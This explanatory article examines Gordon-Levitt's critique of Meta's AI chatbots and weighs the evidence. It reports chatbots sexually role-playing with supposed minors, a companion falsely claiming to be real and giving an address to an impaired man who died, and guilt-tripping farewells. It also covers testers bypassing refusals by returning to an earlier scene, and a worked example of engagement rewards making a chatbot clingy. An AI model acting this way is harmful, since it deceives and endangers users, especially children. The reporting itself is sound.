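# Joseph Gordon-Levitt's criticism of Meta's AI chatbots and their dealings with minors

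## What Meta's chatbot rules allowed, as reported in August 2025

In a New York Times opinion video on 30 September 2025, the American actor and filmmaker Joseph Gordon-Levitt criticized Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, for letting its AI chatbots hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. The charge came from an internal Meta rulebook that the news agency Reuters had described on 14 August.

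### The chatbots and the rulebook

Meta's chatbots, programs that converse in text or speech, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce likely replies. The company's general assistant, Meta AI, is available from the search bar of its apps and answers questions, helps with homework or chats. Users can choose its voice, and the options have included the voices of well-known actors. Meta also offers AI characters, separate chatbots with invented personalities and profile pictures. Users make most of these from a template, but Meta made some itself, including an older-sister figure named "Big sis Billie". Many of the characters serve as AI companions, which present themselves as a friend or partner in a continuing relationship with the user. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), Meta's product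 staff had hoped that people would use the characters to plan holidays and talk about sport, but companionship became the main use.

Meta offered its chatbots to users aged 13 and over. The chatbots appeared in the same inbox as messages from friends, so teenagers did not have to look for them or install anything.

The rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", runs to more than 200 pages. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described it in two articles that the Pulitzer Prizes have since republished. Meta's employees and contractors used it while they built and trained the chatbots. Such training depends partly on people who judge a model's answers, and their judgements shape how it answers. The rulebook gave these people a common standard by listing acceptable and unacceptable answers to each sample prompt, with the reasons, according to TechCrunch's *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed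 to have romantic chats* (2025).

According to the rulebook, "acceptable" answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz explained that an acceptable answer might be a poor one, but nobody would adjust the model because of it. The standards therefore set a minimum for chatbot answers. The passages that Reuters published did not direct trainers to make a chatbot court a child, only to leave the model unchanged if it did.

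### What the rules permitted

Meta's rules stated, "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual," and gave examples of acceptable answers. In one example, the user presented as a high-school pupil and addressed the chatbot as a lover, and the acceptable answer declared love and narrated physical intimacy with the user. In another, a user who gave their age as eight invited a comment on their body, and the acceptable answer praised it as an admirer would. The stated reason was that a chatbot was allowed to describe a child in terms that showed the child's attractiveness.

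The rules did require trainers to reject answers that described a child under 13 as sexually desirable. *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025) reported, alongside what the rules permitted, that trainers also had to reject answers that described sexual actions to a child during role-play.

Both limits offered less protection than they may appear to. Under the first, trainers had to distinguish praising a child's attractiveness, which was allowed, from suggesting that the child was desirable, which was not. The sample answer for the eight-year-old came very close to doing the latter. The first limit also covered only children under 13, the age at which Meta allows people to join. For teenagers who were entitled to use the chatbots, the only protection among the published passages was the ban on describing sexual actions, and the sample answer to the high-school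 pupil came very close to breaking it.

According to the document itself, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, and so had its chief ethicist.

The standards were also permissive on matters that did not involve children. They allowed Meta AI to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or to recommend healing crystals for advanced cancer, because Meta had no rule that information must be accurate. Meta also did not restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real people or from proposing to meet them. Horwitz's second article was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment from a stroke. The chatbot Big sis Billie flirted with him on Facebook Messenger, assured him that it was real and gave him a New York address. He set out in the dark to catch a train there, fell, and died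 of his injuries in March 2025.

### Meta's reply

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them. He said Meta should never have allowed such conversations with children, and that its policies prohibited both content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that the company had enforced those prohibitions inconsistently. Meta also told TechCrunch that the document had contained erroneous "notes and annotations".

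Meta made the deletions only after Reuters sent it questions earlier that August, and said it was still revising the standards. It left in place other passages that Reuters had flagged, including one that allowed romantic role-play with adults. Meta declined to release the updated version, so outsiders could not check what, if anything, had replaced the deleted lines.

The word "erroneous" is hard to accept at face value. Meta's staff wrote a general permission, with examples and reasons, and several departments approved it. A mistake could still survive such a review, since approval of more than 200 pages does not prove that the chief ethicist or any particular lawyer read the lines about an eight-year-old. But Horwitz stressed to Hendrix that this was an operational document that Meta was using to train its model, so a mistake in it would affect the model's behavior.

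### Zuckerberg's complaint

Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Reuters that the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. As an advertising business, Meta turns engagement into revenue. Two of the employees said that in meetings in 2024, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg scolded product managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this.

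Horwitz had reported a similar episode in April 2025 in The Wall Street Journal, where he then worked. At the hacker conference Defcon in 2023, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. This was much harder with Meta's chatbot than with its rivals, but Meta's was also duller. Product managers afterwards told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. The team loosened the limits, including by exempting romantic role-play from the ban on explicit content, despite staff warnings that this would give minors access to chatbots that would act out sexual fantasies. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

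Internal documents later emerged from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general had brought against Meta. They indicated that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The details in Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) are more mixed. A summary of a February 2024 meeting recorded that Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed", and two employees wrote the following month that he had rejected parental controls. But a different message from that February recorded his belief that companions should not have sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romantic exchanges with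 characters posing as minors. Stone pointed to those instructions and accused the state of cherry-picking.

Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages that the state cited, so his wishes are known only through other people. But people in different meetings and different years describe the same pressure towards looser limits. None of their accounts shows whether he ever saw the sentence about romantic conversations with children.

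### What the chatbots did in tests

The rulebook is evidence of what Meta was prepared to tolerate, but much weaker evidence of what its chatbots said to teenagers. Reuters did not report that a chatbot had sent either sample answer to a real child. Evidence of how the chatbots behaved has to come from people who tested them.

The Wall Street Journal held hundreds of test conversations over several months, beginning in January 2025. It tested both Meta AI and user-made characters with users of different ages, and some of the Instagram accounts were listed as belonging to 13-year-olds. Both kinds of chatbot engaged in sexual role-play with supposed minors, including in the licensed voices of celebrities, and sometimes escalated it. Some user-made characters posed as minors for adult users. Meta AI often refused at first or steered the scene towards something innocent, such as building a snowman,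 but the testers regularly got past this by asking it to go back to the previous scene.

If the wording that Reuters later published was already in force that spring, the most graphic of these exchanges broke Meta's own rules, which prohibited describing sexual actions to a child. The leaked rules allowed the romantic approach, but the rest was a failure of enforcement, and Meta's staff knew about it. One employee had written in an internal note that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts, even when the user claimed to be 13.

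Meta called the Journal's testing manipulative and "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The objection has some merit, because deliberately trying to make a chatbot misbehave shows what it can produce but reveals little about how often it does so with ordinary users. The Journal itself compared its method to red-teaming, in which a company attacks its own product to find faults. Still, asking a chatbot to return to an earlier scene is hardly a sophisticated attack, and some testers had stated their age and school year at the start.

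The company still made a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which would not go beyond kissing in role-play, and curbed explicit talk in the celebrity voices. Zuckerberg had already agreed, in late 2024, to bar registered teenagers from user-made characters. These measures depended on the age listed on the account. Shortly before publication, the Journal found that Meta AI still often permitted sexual role-play when a user merely said they were underage.

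Horwitz told Hendrix that his chatbot project had spanned his time at both the Journal and Reuters, so the two outlets' findings are not independent. Others ran similar tests. A researcher for the campaign group ParentsTogether Action posed as a 14-year-old and asked Meta AI for advice about a date with a 24-year-old from the internet. According to the group's *Parent Advisory*, Meta AI encouraged her, then played the 24-year-old in a romantic scene and approved of her lying to her parents. This was a single conversation, and the group published it while campaigning against Meta.

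Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, ran much broader tests with a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine. Its testers used teenage accounts on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app to raise subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders, drugs and sex. On 28 August 2025, two weeks after the Reuters articles, Common Sense Media (2025) recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI.

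Common Sense Media's full assessment, *Meta AI*, found that the filters for teenage accounts had become much better at blocking sexual content since Meta's fixes, although they did not always stop explicit role-play. They also missed dangerous situations described without explicit words. One tester, posing as a 14-year-old, described a teacher's sexual abuse, and Meta AI asked further questions but never suggested that she tell a trusted adult or the authorities. Robbie Torney, who directs the organisation's AI programmes, appeared before a Senate subcommittee in September. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), he wrote that the problem of sexual role-play with teenagers "has not been fixed" and did not mention the improvement.

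The worst results were unrelated to romance. Even when a tester's prompts clearly concerned suicide or self-harm, only about one conversation in five produced a suitable crisis response. Meta AI recommended weight-loss influencers to an account that had described a month of near-starvation. Companions told testers that they were real people with families, and one claimed to have seen a tester in the school hallway. Torney also said that his colleagues were still getting harmful answers from Meta AI on 12 September, and that The Washington Post had reviewed the tests and corroborated many of the results.

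Common Sense Media was petitioning Meta to keep minors away from its AI companions, and its testers chose prompts to probe for weaknesses, so the one-in-five figure does not estimate what happens in everyday use. But a crisis response has to work on exactly the prompts the testers wrote, and the figure is hard to interpret in Meta's favour.

### The first letters from Washington, and a prize

Politicians had written to Meta about its chatbots before the rulebook came out. Senators wrote to Zuckerberg about the Journal's findings on 29 April, within days of their publication (U.S. Senate, 2025). A month later, the attorneys general of South Carolina and 27 other states asked Meta whether it had removed safeguards to allow sexual role-play, and whether minors could still access such role-play (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025).

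In response to the Reuters articles, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, announced on 15 August that the Senate subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, which he chaired, would investigate. In a letter to Zuckerberg, included in his office's *'Kids Deserve Protection'* (2025), he demanded every draft and version of the Content Risk Standards by 19 September. He also wanted to know who had approved the rules and how long they had been in effect, which Meta had left out of its reply to Reuters.

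Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Meta on 8 September asking it to bar minors from its chatbots entirely. Meta had disregarded the same request from him in 2023. Markey (2025) also noted that Meta's staff had written repeated examples in the rulebook of how a chatbot might talk to a child, although Meta says it keeps children off its platforms.

In 2026 Horwitz and his Reuters colleague Engen Tham won the Pulitzer Prize for Beat Reporting. The prize honoured their work on Meta's willingness to expose users, including children, to scams and AI manipulation. The winning entry included the two chatbot articles and investigations of fraudulent advertising on the company's platforms.

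## The September 2025 video and Meta's answer

### From journal entry to opinion video

In July 2025 Zuckerberg released a video about Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's new AI division. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans. Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them reach their goals and be better friends. According to Deseret News, he expected people to spend less time on productivity software and more time creating and connecting.

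Gordon-Levitt wrote a journal entry in reply, then turned it into a film in which he answers clips of Zuckerberg's speech one by one. He sent the film to The New York Times, whose staff made it shorter and snappier and published their edit on 30 September. Gordon-Levitt described this in *I co-starred with Mark Zuckerberg in a new video*, a post on the site of his creative platform, HitRecord, where he also released the longer version with a transcript. He wrote that millions of people had seen the video and that lawmakers, doctors and fellow parents had been contacting him.

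Press quotations show that the published edit kept most of Gordon-Levitt's argument. Deseret News quoted his remarks on superintelligence, the two sample answers from Meta's rulebook, his anger as the father of an eight-year-old, and his appeal to voters. TheWrap's *Meta Suggests Joseph Gordon-Levitt Is Against Its AI* quotes him as saying in the edit that nobody knows how many children have already met this "synthetic intimacy", his term for the feeling of closeness that a chatbot produces in its user. The longer transcript has "this kind of content" instead.

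The longer version also included his account of Meta's advertising business, a statement that Meta had apologised, and a call to put Zuckerberg on trial. Neither outlet quoted these passages, so they may have been cut.

### The argument

The longer film begins with Meta's financial motive. After Zuckerberg's promise that AI will help people become who they aspire to be, Gordon-Levitt asks whether Meta cares about that at all. He answers that Meta wants as much of people's attention as it can get because it sells advertising. He expects its AI, like its social media, to "hook you, keep you, and monetize your attention."

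Zuckerberg then says that many uses of the technology will be "more personal in nature", and Gordon-Levitt suggests that this is Zuckerberg's term for chatbots that get sexual with underage users. Gordon-Levitt reads out the sample answers for the high-school pupil and the eight-year-old, and names the departments that approved the rulebook. He argues that Meta and other companies are paying to keep regulation away because they know that most voters in both parties want it. He expects the first laws to come from the states, so he asks viewers to find out who is running for their state legislature and to reject any candidate who takes the companies' money.

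Gordon-Levitt says that AI could be great in many ways if the law restrained the businesses selling it.

Gordon-Levitt's argument is weakest where it links the rulebook to advertising. The sample answers show what Meta would tolerate, but not that advertising was the reason. What Meta's own employees had told Reuters about engagement was better evidence of that motive, but he did not use it.

He also said that, in his opinion, Zuckerberg and arguably all the staff who had approved the rulebook "should be tried for child abuse". He did not name any law they had broken or any child a chatbot had harmed, and the remark is best read as an expression of anger.

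### Whether Meta designed its chatbots to prey on children

When Gordon-Levitt shared the video on X, he wrote, "Meta's AI algorithms are designed to prey on kids," according to Complex's *Joseph Gordon‑Levitt Warns Meta’s AI Chatbots Pose Risk to Minors*. This is his harshest charge, and the same sentence appears under the title of the longer version. In the film itself, he speaks more loosely of "predatory companies and their algorithms".

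The leaked rules do not support the sentence, since they only told trainers which answers to leave alone. The rules banned descriptions of sexual acts in role-play with children, which a company that wanted its chatbots to seduce children would have had no reason to do. Gordon-Levitt also went too far when he said that Meta found it acceptable for its products to "pursue" such relationships, because in both sample prompts the user raises the subject and the chatbot responds. The Wall Street Journal's testers did see chatbots escalate sexual scenes, which is closer to pursuit, but the most graphic of those scenes went beyond what the published rules allowed.

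Gordon-Levitt has more of a case if "designed" is taken in a weaker sense, since people often hold a manufacturer responsible for harm it foresaw and accepted, even if it didn't want that harm. Meta built its companions to hold people's interest, offered them to 13-year-olds, and loosened the limits after staff had warned that minors would reach sexual role-play. That would justify a charge of recklessness, but "prey" implies that Meta aimed to exploit children, and nothing in the published documents shows this.

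### Whether Meta accepted this with eight-year-olds

Gordon-Levitt said that Meta accepted "romantic or sensual" relationships with high-school pupils and even with eight-year-olds. He quoted the sample answers accurately but left out the rule against describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters report, includes that rule. The sample answer that declared love was for the high-school pupil, not the eight-year-old, so "relationships" is too strong a word for what the rulebook showed at the younger age.

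The charge still holds in substance. The published passages allowed romantic or sensual conversation with "a child" without setting a minimum age, and most parents would consider the answer for the eight-year-old sensual.

Meta's minimum age of 13 does little to help the company here, because a user who gives their age as eight has revealed that they should not have an account. A sensible rule would have required the chatbot to end the conversation, or at least change the subject, but the answer Meta's staff marked as acceptable did neither.

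Two smaller points count against Gordon-Levitt. He described the rules in the present tense about six weeks after Meta said it had deleted the passages, although in the longer version he added that the company had promised adjustments. He also assumed that some children had seen such content when he said that nobody knew how many had. The Journal's tests make this likely, but the testers were adults posing as minors.

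### The apology and the word "superintelligence"

In the longer version, Gordon-Levitt gave Meta too much credit by saying that a spokesperson had "issued an apology". The published statements contain no apology. Stone acknowledged errors without apologising for them. The Decoder (2025) reported that another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, later admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and announced "interim changes", which was probably the closest Meta came to apologising. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, likewise credited the company only with "retractions", made after the material had come to light.

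He made another mistake near the start of both versions, where he said that "the guy who coined the term" superintelligence thought it would probably lead to human extinction. He most likely meant the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word familiar in Silicon Valley, but the word was in use well before Bostrom. Bostrom's claim was also weaker. He argued in the book that an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, is a plausible default outcome, rather than a probable one, if nobody works out how to control such a system. Neither error affects what Gordon-Levitt said about Meta's chatbots.

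### The super PACs

Gordon-Levitt said that "a bunch of big names in Silicon Valley, including Meta" had launched two super PACs committing up to $200 million to suppress AI regulation. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Telecomlive's *Rise of AI lobby in Silicon Valley*, a summary of a press report, gives the same figure and names the committees as Meta California and Leading the Future.

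Meta funded Meta California, while half of Leading the Future's $100 million came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and half from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Viewers could easily have concluded that Meta provided the whole $200 million. That figure was also a maximum, since the itemised sums were $100 million plus "tens of millions" from Meta.

"Suppressing AI regulation" is a critic's description, but a reasonable one. When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that it would support AI-friendly politicians of both parties and follow the pro-industry line of David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. It wanted light rules and a single national standard that would override state laws. Meta targeted the states directly. A week before the video came out, it launched another super PAC, the American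 Technology Excellence Project, to help elect state candidates who favour the US technology industry. Meta told CIO Dive that more than 1,100 AI bills introduced in 2025 were adding to a patchwork of state laws that could hinder innovation. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) described both Meta groups as intended to counter state AI bills that the company considered too burdensome. None of these statements singled out child-safety laws, but a campaign against state AI bills in general could easily include them.

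The companies ended up spending far less than $200 million. Meta put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into its California group. In the summer of 2026 it took back $22 million from the first and $3 million from the second. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) relayed these figures from The New York Times. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. That left the groups with at most $40 million of Meta's money, including about $1.2 million that the California group spent on Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor. Brockman also reportedly cancelled a planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future.

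Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. Stan also cites the writer Molly White's tracker, which found that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. That total includes Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. Adding all of Meta's remaining $40 million would still keep the sum below $120 million, and some of the $79 million went to candidates who favour regulation. The tracker excludes state races, so Leading the Future may have spent somewhat more.

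The largest fight was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. After that, the networks grew more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

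Gordon-Levitt had told viewers that these businesses could be resisted, however powerful they looked, and the results partly support him. His explanation fits less well, because he thought voters would turn against the companies to protect their children, while the anger Sledge described was mostly about data centres and jobs. On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

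His advice to voters is also hard to follow. He told them not to vote for anyone "taking money" from the super PACs, but super PACs cannot give candidates money. They buy their own advertising for or against candidates, who cannot refuse it. Voters would have to look at whom the super PACs were supporting and judge whether those candidates had done anything to earn the support.

### Stone's reply

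Andy Stone answered for Meta in a post on X on 1 October. He asked what qualified an "actor and filmmaker" to comment on AI and "to make a bunch of inaccurate claims". He then suggested that the real reason was Gordon-Levitt's wife, Tasha McCauley, a former member of OpenAI's board, and accused the Times of burying this in the last two seconds of the video.

Stone did not say which claims were inaccurate. He could have disputed the line about an apology, which Meta never made, if the edit kept that line, or the loose use of "pursue". But the central claim was that Meta's rules had marked these answers as acceptable, and Stone had confirmed in August that the passages were real. Any correction would have drawn attention back to those passages.

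Both sides had a point about disclosure. The Times told the New York Post that it had clearly disclosed the "indirect and non-pertinent connection to OpenAI". But OpenAI competes directly with Meta, so viewers of an attack on Meta could reasonably want to know that the speaker's wife had helped to govern OpenAI. If Stone is right that the disclosure appeared for two seconds at the end, it gave viewers little notice.

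The suspicion that Gordon-Levitt was speaking for OpenAI is much less convincing. His wife, McCauley, was one of four OpenAI board members who removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Altman returned within days, and she lost her seat. Gordon-Levitt's video attacked a political campaign that OpenAI's president was helping to fund. Two months earlier, in a column for The Hollywood Reporter, Gordon-Levitt had called the use of artists' work to train AI models a "clear case of theft", a charge that applies to OpenAI as much as to Meta.

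A conflict of interest could still have influenced his choice of target. In the longer version he names no AI company except Meta, even when he describes the super PAC that Brockman funded. Two weeks earlier, Torney had warned the Senate about "Meta AI and others", citing among other cases a New York Times report on a suicidal teenager who had confided in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The film condemns "predatory companies" in general and calls for laws to restrain them, but all its examples of chatbot misconduct come from Meta. One innocent explanation is that the leaked rulebook, which was in the news, was Meta's.

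Gordon-Levitt's marriage does not change what the rulebook contained. It might be a reason to check the sample answers he quoted, but he took them from a document that Meta had authenticated, and they match the Reuters report, which viewers could read for themselves.

### Why listen to an actor?

Stone's question about Gordon-Levitt's qualifications matters little for the rulebook, because understanding its sample answers takes no technical training. It matters more when Gordon-Levitt talks about superintelligence, a subject on which he did make a mistake.

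The Times put the question to him again in October 2026. By then the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum had appointed him its "global advocate for human-centric digital governance", a voluntary public role, and he had co-founded the Creators Coalition on AI, which campaigns for fair pay and protection for artists. According to The A.V. Club's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his new U.N.-appointed role, addresses AI impact*, he called it a "very fair question" and replied, "Don't listen to an actor." He said people should instead read *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, look up the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and follow those who work on AI safety and policy. He said he had done that reading, so anyone who did not want to could use him as a "shortcut". He added that much of the work ahead was communication, which is more or less what actors and filmmakers do.

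This claim is more modest than the one Stone attacked, and better. It makes Gordon-Levitt a populariser, whose value depends on how faithfully he passes on what the experts have written. In the same interview, he objected when the Times asked what worried him most about AI, saying that reducing the subject to "one sound bite of fear" was part of the problem. But a year earlier he had promoted his own video with the line about algorithms designed to prey on kids.

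## His wider argument about AI built to hold attention

Gordon-Levitt's video opened with the complaint that Meta builds AI to capture attention and sell it. Over the next year he extended that complaint to the whole AI industry. On 25 November 2025 he warned parents about AI toys. In December he spoke at Utah's AI Summit and at a Fortune conference, and published a post called "Parents Need To Parent". In a New York Times interview in October 2026 he said that AI models were being "trained to hijack your intimacy", as Ray (2026) reported in *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*.

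Gordon-Levitt argues that a company that sells advertising earns more when people spend more time with its products. People spend more time with something they feel close to, so the company has a reason to train and design chatbots that produce synthetic intimacy. In his view, children are the least able to resist it, and they may lose practice in dealing with real people. He expects self-regulation, in which companies rely on their own rules and reviewers, to fail because a company that holds back will lose users to one that does not. He therefore concludes that legal limits are necessary.

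In Utah on 2 December, Gordon-Levitt asked, "What's a great way to get your attention?" and answered that it was to form a relationship with the user, according to Deseret News (2025).

### Advertising

Meta gets around 98 percent of its revenue from advertising, according to Neowin's *Meta will soon start using your chats with its AI* (2025). On 1 October, the day after Gordon-Levitt's video came out, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and is then shown hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, and ads for boots. Instagram changed its privacy policy accordingly on 16 December, as Naidu (2025) recorded in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

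Users could opt out of having their AI chats used for advertising only by not using Meta AI, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*. The linguist Emily Bender told Roytburg that the change probably gave Meta more financial reason to keep people chatting. Meta replied that no ads would appear inside the chats and that it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to target ads. Its published list of excluded subjects does not mention loneliness or romance.

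The link between chatbot conversations and advertising is less direct for teenagers. Meta had earlier announced that ads for under-18s would draw only on their age and location, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta introduces new ad targeting limits for teens*. If that limit also covers AI chats, what a 14-year-old tells a chatbot does not help Meta choose ads for them. Meta could still profit from the conversation, because a teenager who opens Instagram to talk to a chatbot will probably see ads elsewhere in the app.

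Gordon-Levitt focuses on advertising, but his argument also applies to subscriptions. Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta AI would eventually earn money from either ads or subscriptions, and a user who feels attached to a companion has a reason to keep paying for it.

### How a chatbot could learn to keep people talking

At the Sundance film festival in early 2026, Gordon-Levitt told The Hollywood Reporter that AI companies run "the same exact algorithms" as social media. He said one algorithm picks the next video and another picks the next word of a chatbot's sentence, and both use slot machine techniques to keep users from leaving.

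This is wrong as a general description. A video platform can rank its videos by how long it expects each person to watch, but training a language model doesn't have to involve holding users' attention. A company can add that goal, though, with surprisingly little effort.

Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot that it is time for bed. The chatbot usually wishes them good night, but one time in ten it hints at a secret it was about to share. The company's records show that the first reply brings no further messages on average and the second brings three. The company uses this number as the reward in training. In a common form of such training, the ideal result follows a simple rule:

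new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Here β sets how closely the model must stick to its old behaviour. With β = 1, the good-night reply keeps its weight of 0.9, while the hint's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e³, or about 2.0. The chatbot now hints at a secret 69 percent of the time (2.0 / 2.9). The numbers are invented, but they show how a company's rewarding longer conversations can be enough to make a chatbot clingy, without anyone telling it to be.

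At least one company has tuned a chatbot for engagement and published the results. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described how they did this on the companion app Chai. They trained a second model to predict which replies would keep people engaged, had the chatbot draft several replies each time, and discarded those the second model scored low. In tests with groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70 percent longer.

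Chatbots on other companion apps sometimes pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps, which did not include Meta's chatbots. In roughly two out of five, the chatbot answered with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14-fold. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The study does not show that the companies intended this, since a model could also learn to be clingy from the human writing it was trained on.

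The evidence about Meta concerns its product decisions, beginning with Zuckerberg's complaint about boring chatbots. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was also training customisable chatbots to message users first and follow up on earlier conversations, to bring people back. Meta was deliberately trying to hold attention through a continuing relationship, but this does not show that it rewards its models for intimacy, as the phrase "trained to hijack your intimacy" suggests.

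### AI toys

Just before Black Friday, Gordon-Levitt warned about new talking toys in a short video that spread on Instagram and Reddit. He compared them with Teddy Ruxpin, a toy bear from the 1980s that played a cassette. According to The Daily Dot's *Don't let them do these things*, he said the new toys contained "billion-dollar algorithms" built for "engagement optimization", which he said meant taking as much of a child's time and attention as possible.

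His financial explanation is weaker for AI toys. Parents usually pay for a toy up front, and a stuffed bear has no news feed to fill with ads. If the toy sends each question to a large language model, long conversations may even cost the maker money, unless the family pays for a subscription. Some of these toys still behave much as he feared. The consumer group PIRG tested several for its *Trouble in Toyland* report that November and found that some acted dismayed when the user said they had to leave. A toy can do that simply because its makers instructed a general-purpose model to act as a child's best friend.

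### How many teenagers use companions

Nearly three in four American teenagers have used an AI companion, and half use one regularly, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). The figures come from a survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) reports that 719 came from a panel based on random sampling and 341 from a nonrandom panel. "Regularly" meant at least a few times a month, and only 13 percent used companions daily, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*.

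The survey defined companions as digital friends or characters that people can text or talk with whenever they want. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) pointed out that this included general chatbots such as ChatGPT when teenagers used them that way. The survey's author, Michael Robb, told Education Week (2025) that the result was high enough that some teenagers might have confused companions with chatbots in general, but he thought the real number was probably still large.

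A later survey that asked what teenagers did with chatbots found much lower rates of personal use. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reported that 16 percent had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. More than half had used them to find information or do schoolwork. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers and their parents in the autumn of 2025, according to Courthouse News. The figures for personal use could leave out some companionship, since a teenager who role-plays with a character might call it entertainment, which 47 percent reported.

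Meta has a modest share of this market. Pew found that 20 percent of teenagers used Meta AI and 59 percent used ChatGPT, according to Gallagher (2025) in *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills*. Based on Pew's numbers, at most 12 percent of teenagers have turned to Meta AI for emotional support, and the true share is probably far smaller, though even a few percent of American teenagers is hundreds of thousands of people.

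### Loneliness, empathy and harm

Gordon-Levitt's claims about child development draw on Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University and the author of *The Anxious Generation*. In Gordon-Levitt's retelling, young brains develop through contact with other people, and a chatbot's imitation of that contact does not have the same effect. In Utah he went much further, saying that people who learn about relationships from chatbots would produce a civilisation "lacking empathy". He raised the decline of empathy again in the October 2026 interview.

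Haidt is best known for work on smartphones and social media, so applying it to chatbots takes an extra inference. The worry that companions erode empathy is reasonable, but the Common Sense Media survey only partly supports it. A third of the teenagers who used companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. Yet most teenagers still preferred human interaction, according to Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025). A survey taken at one moment also cannot show whether anyone's empathy is declining because of companions.

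Experiments can provide better evidence, but the best-known ones were done on adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Personal conversation slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended conversation but tended to reduce emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialized less. This fits Gordon-Levitt's warning, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have chatted more.

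Companions may also help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and a partly different team found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. People who used one over a week felt less lonely after their sessions. The relief was real, which complicates Gordon-Levitt's criticism that the interaction is "fake". But a week is a short time, and a product can comfort someone each evening and still leave them with fewer friends a year later. The participants were also adults, who already had some experience of friendship to compare with the companion.

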